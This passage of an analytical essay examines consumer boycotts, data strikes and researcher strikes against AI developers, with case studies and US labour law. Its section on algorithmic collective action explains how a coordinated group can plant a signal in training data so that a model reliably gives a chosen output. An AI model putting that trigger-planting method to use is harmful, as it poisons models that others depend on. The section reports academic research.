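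The contract was a good trigger partly because OpenAI had announced it on a particular day and a competitor had just turned down similar work. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that a Reddit post headed "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!" received 30,000 upvotes, so anyone who read it could see that many others were angry too. But people could still dispute whether OpenAI had done wrong. QuitGPT said that the company had accepted "any lawful purpose", including killer robots, while Axios reports that the Defense Department had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's.

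QuitGPT also tried to make leaving easy. It recommended Claude, Gemini and several privacy-focused chatbots, but strongly advised against Elon Musk's Grok. In *Quit ChatGPT*, the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) claimed that leaving takes ten seconds. His Guardian article argues that the great boycotts succeeded because they asked for small acts, such as buying a different brand of coffee. TechRadar was less sure that quitting is easy, since some people rely on ChatGPT throughout their personal and working lives.

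### What the campaign's numbers count

In February, TechRadar reported more than 17,000 signed pledges on the campaign's website, while Dagens (2026) reported a claim of 700,000. Neither outlet could verify the figures, and Geo News' *'QuitGPT' explained* (2026) found no confirmed data on cancellations. The claims grew after the Pentagon deal, and Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026) reports the latest one.

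| Date in 2026 | Number claimed | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| February | More than 17,000 | People who signed to say that they had cancelled or would cancel |
| February | 700,000 | Pledges to cancel, as Dagens describes them |
| 2 March | More than 1.5 million | People who cancelled, signed up or shared boycott messages |
| Early March | More than 2.5 million | People who cancelled, pledged to stop or shared news of the boycott |
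| June | 4 million | An estimate from website signatures, social media shares and app data |

These numbers are not comparable with one another, because the later ones include people who only shared a post. The campaign also does not explain how it avoids counting someone three times if they sign the pledge, share it and delete the app. OpenAI would lose $340,000 a month if all 17,000 signers cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, and $50 million a month if all 2.5 million people in the March count did.

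Some reporters overstated the claims. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* says 2.5 million users had already left, then explains that the figure includes social media shares. Common Dreams describes the earlier 1.5 million as people who had cancelled or stopped using ChatGPT.

Better evidence comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that nearly four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. Deletions were about three times their usual rate over the next few days. New US downloads fell by 13% on the Saturday and by another 5% on the Sunday.

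A fourfold rise in deletions can still involve few people. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes an app each day, the rise means four do. The number of Americans using ChatGPT each day was about 2% lower than in the previous week, and visits to the website were 17% lower. Lee dates both comparisons to a Monday, so the weekend may explain part of these falls. Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and Sensor Tower's figures don't cover cancellations.

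Claude gained users. It reached the top of Apple's US app chart on 28 February, and on 2 March its US downloads overtook ChatGPT's for the first time. Lee's daily figures imply that its American users increased by about 27% in three days. But the new users had not necessarily left ChatGPT. Anthropic's refusal was front-page news, the company had recently made it easier to import saved memories into Claude, and the app had been ranked only 124th a month earlier.

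Claude was also much smaller than ChatGPT, whose mobile audience was 60 times as large. On 2 March, Claude's daily users worldwide rose by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%, so ChatGPT added about 18 times as many daily users.

By then ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to KTVU, and in June Tom's Guide still considered the campaign unlikely to slow AI adoption on its own. But continued growth doesn't prove that a boycott has failed. If 5 million people leave because of the boycott and 20 million join for other reasons, the total rises by 15 million instead of 20 million. A jump in deletions doesn't prove success either, since some of the users who leave may return within a month and others would have left anyway. To measure a boycott's effect, researchers have to estimate what customers would have done without it.

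### Boycotts with measured effects

Researchers have estimated how boycotts affected sales of a few ordinary products. In July 2020 the head of Goya Foods, an American company known for its beans, praised President Trump. Trump's critics called for a boycott, and his supporters urged one another to buy more. In a 2023 study, Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu examined purchases by a large panel of American households. Boycott calls dominated social media, but Goya's sales rose by about 22%. New customers in strongly Republican areas accounted for much of the increase, which disappeared within three weeks. The researchers found no comparable fall in Democratic areas or among the Latino customers who buy most of Goya's products.

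A campaign against OpenAI could provoke the same reaction, because QuitGPT began as a protest against donations to Trump's cause. Trump had also just told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, which gave his supporters a reason to avoid Claude. App data show only the net result of people leaving and joining for opposite political reasons.

The boycott of Bud Light did far more damage. Conservatives stopped buying the beer in April 2023 after a promotion with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu found that sales over the next three months were about 28% lower than in the same period of earlier years, and they stayed low long afterward. Drinkers could buy a similar beer from the same shelf at a similar price. They also drink beer in company, where friends notice the brand. Most chatbot users could switch about as easily, but few people would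 see them do it.

In 2011, a Facebook page called on Israelis to stop buying cottage cheese, which had risen steeply in price since the government deregulated it in 2006. Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel estimated that demand at the start would have been 30% higher without the boycott. Producers cut prices immediately, and prices remained low more than six years later. Prices fell further than the change in demand could explain, which the researchers attribute to producers' fears that the boycott would spread to other products or lead to regulation and lawsuits.

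These shoppers boycotted to get cheaper cheese for themselves, so they were not outsiders. The case is therefore better evidence about how companies respond than about whom a campaign can recruit. The demand was also cheap to meet, and anyone could check it by reading the price.

Brayden King looked at a wider range of cases in 2008, using newspaper reports of boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott received a lot of media attention, and when their sales or reputation were already declining. The study was observational, and newspapers may overlook boycotts that fail quietly, but it suggests that a boycott can work through publicity even if the company loses few sales. QuitGPT had publicity. Bregman also claimed in March that ChatGPT's market share was collapsing. If so, OpenAI would be more vulnerable, though it still had many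 users.

People join boycotts even though one person's purchases make almost no difference. Andrew John and Jill Klein called this the boycott puzzle in a 2003 paper. They suggested that some participants overestimate their own influence, while others want to express anger, avoid feeling guilty about dealing with the company, or think well of themselves. Like the desire to punish, those motives can lead someone like Anna to join whether or not the boycott succeeds. But if she only wants to avoid guilt, she may not care about a demand that OpenAI could meet to win her back.

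### Customers who buy for many people

A campaign aimed at businesses or public bodies has fewer people to persuade, and each of them controls more money. In 2020, American civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July in protest at hate speech on the platform. More than 1,000 companies joined the campaign, called Stop Hate for Profit. Facebook's revenue from July to September was still 22% higher than a year earlier.

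The boycott may still have reduced revenue, since online spending was growing quickly during the pandemic and could have hidden the loss. But Facebook depended little on its largest advertisers. The top 100 had supplied 16% of its revenue in the previous quarter, so it would have lost about 5% of a quarter's revenue if they had all stopped advertising for a month. Most of its revenue came from millions of smaller businesses, many of which had no other way to reach customers as effectively. Facebook agreed to appoint a senior executive for civil rights, but the organisers complained that it had met few of their demands.

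American school districts had a more direct dispute with Google in 2026. In August the company said it had switched on its Gemini chatbot for many pupils using Google Classroom, its software for managing schoolwork. Weeks later, New York and Los Angeles, the country's two largest districts, announced one-year moratoriums on generative AI, according to KSL's *Los Angeles schools block Google's AI features, consider dropping tech giant's products*. New York's moratorium covered elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles banned all pupils from using AI on school devices.

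Google partly gave way in early November, agreeing to switch off its AI tools for schools unless administrators turned them on. But it counted Google Search as one of those tools, because Search shows AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above the results, so a district that refused AI would also lose Search. Engadget's *LA school district blocks Google's AI search features* quotes a Google executive's explanation that "search and AI are deeply integrated".

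Parents' groups protested in seven cities the following week, according to Mother Jones. About 30 people gathered outside Google's Chicago office, the education reporter Makiya Seminera wrote. More than 500 Google employees signed a petition asking the company to reconsider. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using monopoly power to force AI into schools.

Los Angeles soon found a way around Google's terms. Members of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens LA spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee on Friday 13 November, and by Monday the AI summaries had disappeared from school devices. The district probably used third-party software to hide them. It made no formal announcement, and PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026) reports that parents and pupils were surprised. Fairfax County in Virginia has built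 its own tool to remove the summaries.

The New York, Los Angeles and Chicago school districts were all considering other search engines. Chicago said it would "look to other search solutions" if it could not suppress the summaries, according to Seminera. New York's district has about 900,000 pupils and Los Angeles's about half a million, so a few officials could move more users than QuitGPT could hope to recruit one at a time. The officials could also act without wondering whether a million strangers would join them.

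Districts would find it harder to leave Google altogether. Many bought its cheap Chromebook laptops during the pandemic, and teachers set and collect work through its software. Districts can replace the search engine without replacing the laptops, so a threat to do only that is more believable. A district that hides the summaries but keeps everything else solves its own problem without hurting Google much, and then has less reason to help other districts change the company's policy.

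Google may also have had more at stake than its business with schools. In NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026), Tracy Pizzo, a former employee, pointed out that Google had recently defeated two antitrust cases brought by publishers. She said the judge had accepted that search and AI were a single product. An off switch for schools would be evidence that Google could separate them. Antitrust experts told NPR they were not entirely convinced, though they did not dismiss the idea. If Pizzo is right, Google could rationally accept losing several large districts to protect its position in court.

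The outcome was still open at the start of December, when Merod (2026) found in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* that opposition from district leaders and policymakers was growing. The districts weren't entirely outsiders, because they were protecting their own pupils. They show how much leverage an institutional customer can have, but they had a stronger reason to use it than a company would have if asked to drop a chatbot over someone else's grievance.

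### Withholding data

Users supply AI companies with data as well as money. A company can train its models on what people type, rate or click, so even a customer who pays nothing can withhold data. Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen used the term "data strike" for a coordinated refusal to supply such data.

In a 2019 paper, Vincent and colleagues simulated "data strikes" against a system that recommends films, using a public set of ratings. A user who boycotts the service stops giving it her business. If she also withholds or deletes her ratings, the system has less data on what similar people like, and its recommendations may get worse for users who stay. The researchers concluded that data strikes could add to the pressure of an ordinary boycott, and that users may have more power over technology companies than over other firms.

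The effect of withholding data depends heavily on how many people take part. A model usually learns less from each additional batch of similar data, so losing 1% of its ratings may hardly matter. A strike also can't remove what a model has learned unless the company retrains it. Chatbot developers depend less on their users' data than a film service does, because they also draw on books, websites and paid specialists.

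A group can have more influence by coordinating the data it does supply. Moritz Hardt and colleagues published a theory of this in 2023. Suppose members of a group add a distinctive signal to their data and pair it with an outcome they want, such as a particular job category for a résumé. The group succeeds if the trained model gives that outcome whenever the signal appears. The probability of success, S, has a lower bound:

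S ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × Δ × ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

Here α is the group's share of the training data, and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Δ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the ordinary data favour a different outcome when the signal appears. The last term allows for a model that doesn't fit its data perfectly, and ε measures how far the fit falls short.

Take the hardest case, where Δ is 1, and assume that the model fits its data perfectly, so that ε is 0. If the signal appears in one of every 1,000 ordinary examples, a group that supplies 1% of the data will succeed at least 90% of the time:

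1 − (0.99/0.01) × 0.001 = 0.901

If the signal is common, appearing in one of every ten ordinary examples, the group needs to supply half of all the data to get about the same guarantee. A small group can therefore control how a model responds to something rare, but changing how a chatbot behaves in general would require a much larger group. The developer could also filter out suspicious data, which the bound does not account for.

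Several groups may try this at once for different reasons. Vincent later tested what happens when two groups do, with Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025). Each group put its own signal into résumés that a small language model learned to sort into job categories. Each could succeed almost every time when acting alone, but success fell to about 25% in some conditions when both acted at once.

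In one of these cases, two groups with different aims and different signals interfered with each other because the software that converts text into units for the model treated the signals as identical. One group needed nearly twice as many participants as the other to succeed. With another pair of signals, the groups did not interfere, and at low participation they helped each other.

Karan and colleagues also simulated groups that tried to raise or lower the ranking of certain films. When one group promoted some films and another demoted others, the two hindered each other, even if their members had very different tastes. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

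Cancelled subscriptions add up without coordination. If one person leaves OpenAI over a donation and another over a military contract, the company loses $20 a month from each, whether or not they have heard of each other. Groups that try to change a model through its data, however, may need to coordinate with campaigns they don't know exist. The experiments used much smaller models than the ones behind today's chatbots, so the exact figures are unlikely to carry over.

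### Lost subscriptions and investors' money

By September 2026 the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted people to boycott all generative AI. He worries mainly that language models are unreliable and that companies are giving them too much power over the world. He thinks the resulting catastrophes could include engineered diseases and attacks on critical infrastructure. He would prefer government action, but he has lost faith in the US government and regards a boycott as a last resort. He wants the boycott to last until developers get "their house in order", and in the meantime he wants them to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust.

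One objection to these boycotts is that developers can live on investors' money. Bregman wrote in March that OpenAI was on track to lose $14 billion in 2026. If all 2.5 million people in QuitGPT's count had cancelled a $20-a-month subscription for a year, OpenAI would have lost another $600 million in revenue, about 4% of the projected loss. If only the 17,000 who signed in February had cancelled, it would have lost about $4 million. Either way, it would have saved the cost of running the model for them. Losing a free user may even save the company money, although it also loses her data and the chance to show her advertisements.

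Bregman drew the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's losses. A passage in the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* claims that investors are watching subscriber numbers closely. By June, Tom's Guide was citing reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed paperwork for a possible stock-market listing. If, for illustration, investors valued the company at 20 times its annual revenue, a lasting loss of $600 million in annual revenue would reduce its value by $12 billion.

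Whether such losses are enough depends on what the boycotters demand, since the deterrence condition compares the company's losses with its gains. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic risked losing was worth up to $200 million. If OpenAI's was worth the same, about 830,000 subscribers would have to stay away for a year to offset it, which is less than a tenth of 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The number needed is probably higher, because OpenAI also gains from being on good terms with the government.

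Marcus asks developers for much more. A developer that stopped deploying its models would lose most of its income, and possibly its place in the race, so even a very large boycott might hurt it less than giving in. His boycott would also be harder for customers because they could not switch to a rival, though their money would not go to another developer building the same thing.

Marcus expects critics to ask what happens if China carries on, and he replies that it is time to make a deal with China. Customers cannot negotiate that deal, but they might make politicians more willing to, and King's findings on publicity give some support to the idea that a boycott can have influence beyond lost sales. Marcus's boycott still looks like a very weak way to force developers to pause by cutting their revenue. A narrower boycott like QuitGPT has a better chance of making a particular contract not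 worth having.

### What American law protects

Boycotters in the United States have substantial legal protection. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand racial equality. The merchants sued for lost earnings, and the state's courts held the boycotters liable. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the US Supreme Court overturned that judgment.

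The court held that the First Amendment protects a nonviolent boycott that seeks political and social change. The protection covers speeches, marches, picketing and efforts to persuade others to join, including publicly naming people who kept shopping at the boycotted stores. A state cannot make participants pay for business losses caused by protected activity, though it can make people pay for damage caused by violence or threats. Nobody becomes liable just by belonging to a group in which other members were violent.

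The First Amendment's protection of boycotts has limits. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to lawyers who had jointly stopped taking cases until the government raised their fees, so competitors who boycott for commercial gain cannot rely on it. Courts have disagreed about whether it covers refusing to buy or only the speech around a boycott. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld an Arkansas law requiring companies with state contracts to promise not to boycott Israel. Because the First Amendment restrains only the government, it does not stop a private employer from dismissing someone who joins a boycott.

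## Employees and researchers who withhold work

A million customers who cancel $20-a-month subscriptions cost a developer $240 million a year in revenue. A dozen researchers might cost it as much by withholding their work, if each is worth $20 million a year to the company. Scott Alexander, who argued for organising AI staff on his blog Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, says good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each.

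Researchers can also take away a developer's lead over its rivals. In the earlier example of a developer that gained 1,600 from a breach, 1,500 came from releasing a powerful model first. A walkout that delayed the model until rivals had released theirs would reduce the gain to 100. The developer would then lose the whole gain if a tenth of its customers left for a year.

AI developers can't quickly replace these people, even by spending more money. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has laid nobody off in years and worries about losing staff. The technology changes so fast that a model may be obsolete before a new recruit has learned to work on it. Few tech workers are in this position. JS Tan, who co-wrote a book on tech workers' resistance, told Smith in a Truthout interview that companies covet the engineers who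 build the most advanced models, but that AI will harm the vast majority of tech workers.

OpenAI's staff showed how strong this leverage can be in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Of 770 employees, 738 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and then resigned. Altman returned within days. But the signers had jobs waiting at Microsoft, and many owned shares that would have lost value if the company collapsed. They were protecting their own interests, so the episode is weak evidence that they would threaten to quit for the sake of strangers.

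### What it costs to stop work

In a small group, each person is much more likely to decide the outcome. Suppose a strike needs 20 of a laboratory's 40 key researchers, and each joins independently with probability 0.5. One of them, Maria, decides the outcome if exactly 19 of the other 39 join. The chance of that is about one in eight. Anna's best chance in the million-person boycott was one in 750, but she gave up only $20, while Maria might lose $100,000 in pay. If Maria thought only of herself, success would have to be worth about $800,000 to her before she would join.

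Researchers who are paid partly in shares have even more to lose by withholding work, because if they lose their jobs they usually forfeit the shares they have not yet received. Steinhorn attributes the weakness of tech unions partly to high pay and stock options. In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematics are unionised, compared with 10% in other industries.

Employers can also punish protesters. In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google fired about 28 people that week, according to HR NEWS, and the campaign No Tech for Apartheid puts the eventual total at about 50. Google says everyone it fired had disrupted its offices, but some of the fired workers say many of them never went in.

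An employee who organises a protest may keep her job but lose her influence. Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise a 2018 walkout at Google, said the company told her she would have to abandon her work on AI ethics to stay, according to AI Now Institute's *Google walkout organizer leaves company after claims of retaliation*.

### Two victories in 2018

Thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. About two months after the letter became public, Google said it would not renew its contract. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

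The victory kept Google out of Maven, but other contractors continued the work. The US military has reportedly used the system to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that Google quietly removed its promise from its website in February 2025.

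The other victory came from researchers who did not work at the institution they boycotted. In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Fortune (2018) cites local reports that the centre would write software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. On 4 April, more than 50 AI and robotics researchers said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or contribute to its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

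KAIST responded within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*, and its president soon gave the promise. The 56 signatories ended the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*). They came from 30 countries, and none of them listed a South Korean institution. Toby Walsh, the Australian professor who organised the boycott, had privately asked KAIST for the same promise but had not received it.

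KAIST may not have given up anything by making the promise. In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, the president says that the university never intended to build such weapons and that the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. If so, the boycott produced a clear public statement but did not stop any weapons research. The signatories had no obvious way to check the president's claims.

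### Letters that failed to stop a contract

In 2026 employees again petitioned against military uses of AI, as Google employees had over Project Maven. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* reports that by March nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the uses that Anthropic was refusing to allow the Pentagon. In April about 600 Google employees asked their leaders to avoid classified military work, but Google signed a classified contract with the Pentagon that month.

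Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, had also tried to change the contract from inside. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says he sent proposed contract restrictions to Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive, who passed them to senior policy staff. Nothing came of the proposal, and Turner resigned in June. The contract mentions restrictions on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, but Turner considers them non-binding.

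Companies risked more by refusing the Pentagon than they had in 2018. When Anthropic held out, the Pentagon ordered the military and all its contractors to stop using the company's products. Current and former Google employees also told Nolan that layoffs across the industry had weakened their bargaining power. The companies could ignore a letter without losing any work. Turner argues in Transformer that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. If Turner is right, Dean had more leverage than the 600 signatories, but Turner's claim is a guess.

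In July more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for a collective slowdown in AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for a slowdown, and Hassabis supported him. The letter may have helped persuade them, but by then a growing number of security incidents involving AI agents had also given executives reason to worry.

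### A union drive at Google DeepMind

After writing letters, staff at DeepMind's London office turned to a union. In May 2026, the laboratory's members of the Communication Workers Union voted on requesting recognition, and 98% of those who voted were in favour. The rest of the staff had no vote. The members wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its weapons promise, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They also discussed a "research strike", in which staff would stop doing work likely to improve core products such as the Gemini chatbot.

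Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that Google refused to recognise the CWU and its partner Unite voluntarily, but offered talks through a conciliation service. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) says about 1,000 staff would qualify. Steinhorn puts the number at 1,200, and on 1 December she expected a vote soon.

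The union might not gain a say over military contracts even if it wins the ballot. It asked for recognition to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that business strategy falls outside collective bargaining. The staff could still use the union to organise, and Google could agree to discuss more than the law requires.

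Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who used machine learning to route electricity through power grids, had helped organise the drive. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she began what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday to stop working. She resigned in October over Google's military work. She said afterwards that petitions hadn't been enough: "We should have gone on strike this year."

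Her departure led Google to relax its restrictions on criticism by former employees, though it kept its military contracts. She told the BBC that her employment contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and on the same day Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had also just resigned, published the wording. Nine days later a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google also stopped imposing the lifelong restriction on new recruits but left existing contracts unchanged.

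### Why KAIST was easier to move

| Target | Demand | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Leave Project Maven | Thousands of signatories and several who resigned | Google agreed after about two months |
| KAIST, 2018 | Promise not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | 56 foreign researchers | KAIST promised, and the boycott ended after five days |
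| Google, April 2026 | Avoid classified military work | About 600 signatories | Google signed the contract the same month |
| Four AI developers, July 2026 | Slow down together | More than 1,200 signatories | Two industry leaders backed a slowdown in September |
| Google DeepMind, from May 2026 | End military use, and three other demands | CWU members in London | No recognition by 1 December |

KAIST faced a single demand, which it could meet with a one-sentence statement. The Engineer's *AI and robotics researchers call off boycott of KAIST* reports that Walsh accepted other military uses of AI, which also made the demand easier to meet. The DeepMind staff made four demands of Google, including that it give up existing customers.

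The researchers who signed the KAIST letter also risked little. A professor in Belgium who signed it kept her salary, her colleagues and her research, and perhaps lost a trip to South Korea. KAIST had far more to lose, since a university depends on foreign researchers for joint projects and for its reputation, and the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous AI researchers. Google's employees would have had to risk their own jobs to put similar pressure on the company.

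KAIST had almost nothing to gain by refusing, so even a modest threat met the deterrence condition. The concession over the lifetime clause fits the same pattern, because it was precise, easy for Google to grant and embarrassing to refuse. These cases suggest that researchers can win small changes quickly by withholding cooperation or publicising a grievance, but they don't show that researchers can make a developer give up a valuable contract. The best evidence for that is Maven, which dates from before Google faced serious competition in selling AI.

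### A strike that depends on what rivals do

Alexander thinks AI staff need an organisation but not an officially recognised union. American law protects "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over their working conditions. He suggests that a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" and two employees willing to stand behind it would be enough to start. The employees could then demand information, press the company to keep its promises or threaten to strike.

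His most original proposal is that researchers at competing developers agree to refuse work together. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a looped transformer, a design whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor. The researchers object, and Altman replies that Anthropic will build one first if they refuse. They could then ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If both groups promise to refuse as long as the other does, neither company has to fear that the other will overtake it.

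This is a conditional pledge with about two participants instead of 100,000, so nobody can assume the other side will manage without them. Staff can also see more easily than outsiders whether their own company is breaking the agreement. But they may have to reveal confidential research to warn the other group, and some may doubt that their counterparts would strike. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff are unusually devoted to their chief executive, though some are becoming interested in organising.

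Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build the design. He hopes an agreement between two groups of employees would give the rest of the industry a standard to copy, or give governments a draft for an international pause.

### Which safety demands American law protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied this right to seven non-union workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing machine shop. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Court extended it to some political advocacy. Employees at a paper company could hand out a newsletter about the minimum wage and union law because those issues affected them as employees, but the Court warned that some causes would be too remote to be protected.

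AI safety may often be too remote from employees' own working conditions for the National Labor Relations Act to protect a strike over it. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that the Act did not protect employees who had told a state hotline about dangerous heat in a nursing home, because they had acted for the patients and not to improve their own conditions. An engineer who strikes to protect the public from an unsafe model has much the same problem.

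| Demand | Link with the staff's own conditions | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| No retaliation against people who raise concerns | Direct | Strong |
| More staff for an overworked safety team | Workload | Good, if workload is really the complaint |
| Limits on automating AI research | Job security | Plausible |
| Independent evaluators inside the company | Weak | Doubtful |
| No military contracts, or no looped transformers | Very weak | Poor |

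Alexander expects fear of automation to be a popular first issue for this reason. He also explains that the danger of human extinction wouldn't count as a workplace grievance, because the legal test is whether an event would harm working conditions more than it harmed everything else.

Even when a demand qualifies for protection, the law generally does not protect employees who stay on the payroll and refuse part of their job, so DeepMind's research strike would be risky in the United States. Employees can stop work altogether, but an employer may permanently replace people who strike over economic demands. It must then offer the strikers their jobs back as vacancies arise. The National Labor Relations Act also excludes supervisors and managers, so senior researchers who run teams may have no protection even if they have the most leverage.

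The workers Google dismissed over Nimbus filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board in 2024. The case might have clarified how far the law protects protests about a company's contracts, but HR NEWS found no publicly reported outcome. British law, which covers DeepMind's London staff, also protects only disputes that are mainly about matters such as pay, conditions and dismissals.

Alexander replies that employees can strike without legal protection, because no company would fire dozens of nearly irreplaceable researchers. This is persuasive for a large strike, but a company may still fire a few researchers who are hard to replace. He reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October after accusing them of leaking information about looped transformers, an accusation he thinks was false. An organisation therefore needs legal protection most when it is new and has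 only a few visible members.

### Secondary boycotts

The Act also forbids secondary boycotts, in which a labour organisation pressures one company to stop doing business with another. Google's cloud engineers would probably break this rule if they went on strike to make Google stop renting computers to another developer. The companies affected could sue for damages. An informal staff council may also count as a labour organisation, because the Act defines the term to include almost any group of employees that deals with an employer over working conditions.

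American unions can break the law by refusing work even when their motives are good. In 1980, dockworkers refused to handle cargo going to or from the Soviet Union in protest at its invasion of Afghanistan. They had no dispute with the shipping companies and wanted nothing for themselves, but in 1982 the Supreme Court held that this was an illegal secondary boycott. In the same year, the Court protected customers who had boycotted white merchants in Claiborne County. American law therefore gives people more freedom to withhold their money on behalf of strangers than to withhold their labour through a union.

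Alexander's conditional strike probably avoids this ban if each company's staff strike only against their own employer, and only over what it builds. The strike would be more likely to break the ban if OpenAI's staff also tried to make suppliers or customers cut off Anthropic. Alexander calls the plan borderline. He would welcome a court case, since it would bring publicity and might last longer than it takes to develop human-level AI.

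### When a union loses its exemption from competition law

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to withhold their products. An exemption lets employees strike even though a strike restrains trade. It did not cover the lawyers whose fee boycott the Supreme Court ruled illegal in 1990, because they were independent businesses.

*Allen Bradley v. IBEW* (1945) shows how a union can lose its exemption from antitrust law. A local branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers wanted more work for its members in New York City. It got contractors to buy equipment only from local manufacturers that employed its members, and got those manufacturers to sell in the city only to contractors that also employed them. Outside manufacturers lost their New York customers, and prices rose. The Supreme Court ruled that the union could have pursued its aims through its own strikes,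 but that it lost the exemption when it joined with businesses to control the market.

If the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic agree on their own to refuse work on looped transformers, they have a reasonable claim to the exemption, though a weaker one if the refusal has nothing to do with their jobs. But if Altman and Amodei privately encourage the two groups because both companies want to avoid the expense, a court could treat the strike threats as cover for an agreement between competitors. Alexander acknowledges that much would depend on whether the plan looked like a "nod-and-wink deal" between the two executives.

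A union that bargained openly with both companies would not necessarily be safer. The Supreme Court held in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) that a union loses its antitrust exemption if it agrees with some employers to impose terms on others. If two developers accepted a staff demand on condition that the union force it on Meta, their agreement with the union could fall under that rule. A court would then judge it like any other agreement that restrains competition, and might still find it legal.

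The plan therefore works best legally when the executives oppose it. Alexander presents it partly as a way to help well-meaning executives who aren't free to act, but those executives would have to stay out of it.

### Leaving, staying and becoming replaceable

A researcher who quits deprives the developer of her work and can speak more freely, but she also leaves her colleagues with one fewer ally. Suppose 30 of a laboratory's 100 researchers would refuse a dangerous order, and 25 refusals would stop it. If 10 of the 30 resign in protest and the company replaces them with people who would obey, only 20 would refuse, and the order would go through. Liguori's resignation removed an organiser from the DeepMind union drive shortly before it applied for a ballot.

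This is a good argument against quitting early, but staying achieves nothing if the researcher never uses her position. Turner stayed and tried to influence the Pentagon contract, but the company still signed it. Hundreds of his colleagues also objected and kept working. A threat to resign can combine the advantages of quitting and staying, since the person keeps her influence if the company gives way. OpenAI's staff did not have to leave in 2023 because nearly all of them had threatened to. Alexander says Psst, a nonprofit that gives legal advice to tech workers, can help employees who are considering such a threat.

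Employers can also prepare for a strike. Clarissa Redwine, Tan's co-author, told Smith about New York Times tech workers who planned to walk out on the eve of the 2024 presidential election. Months earlier, management had asked them to make the website robust enough to handle the surge in readers. The strike lasted about a week, but the site largely stayed up and the company offered nothing new. A chatbot would probably keep running through a short strike too, but the developer would lose research time, which matters most when a rival is close behind.

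AI systems that can do research would let developers prepare for strikes much more thoroughly. At first, automation could make a strike more damaging, because a developer loses more output when a researcher who directs many AI agents leaves. This would no longer be true once the agents could work without her. Alexander thinks AI could start to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union before Google can claim that software could replace them.

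## Shareholders who sell or vote

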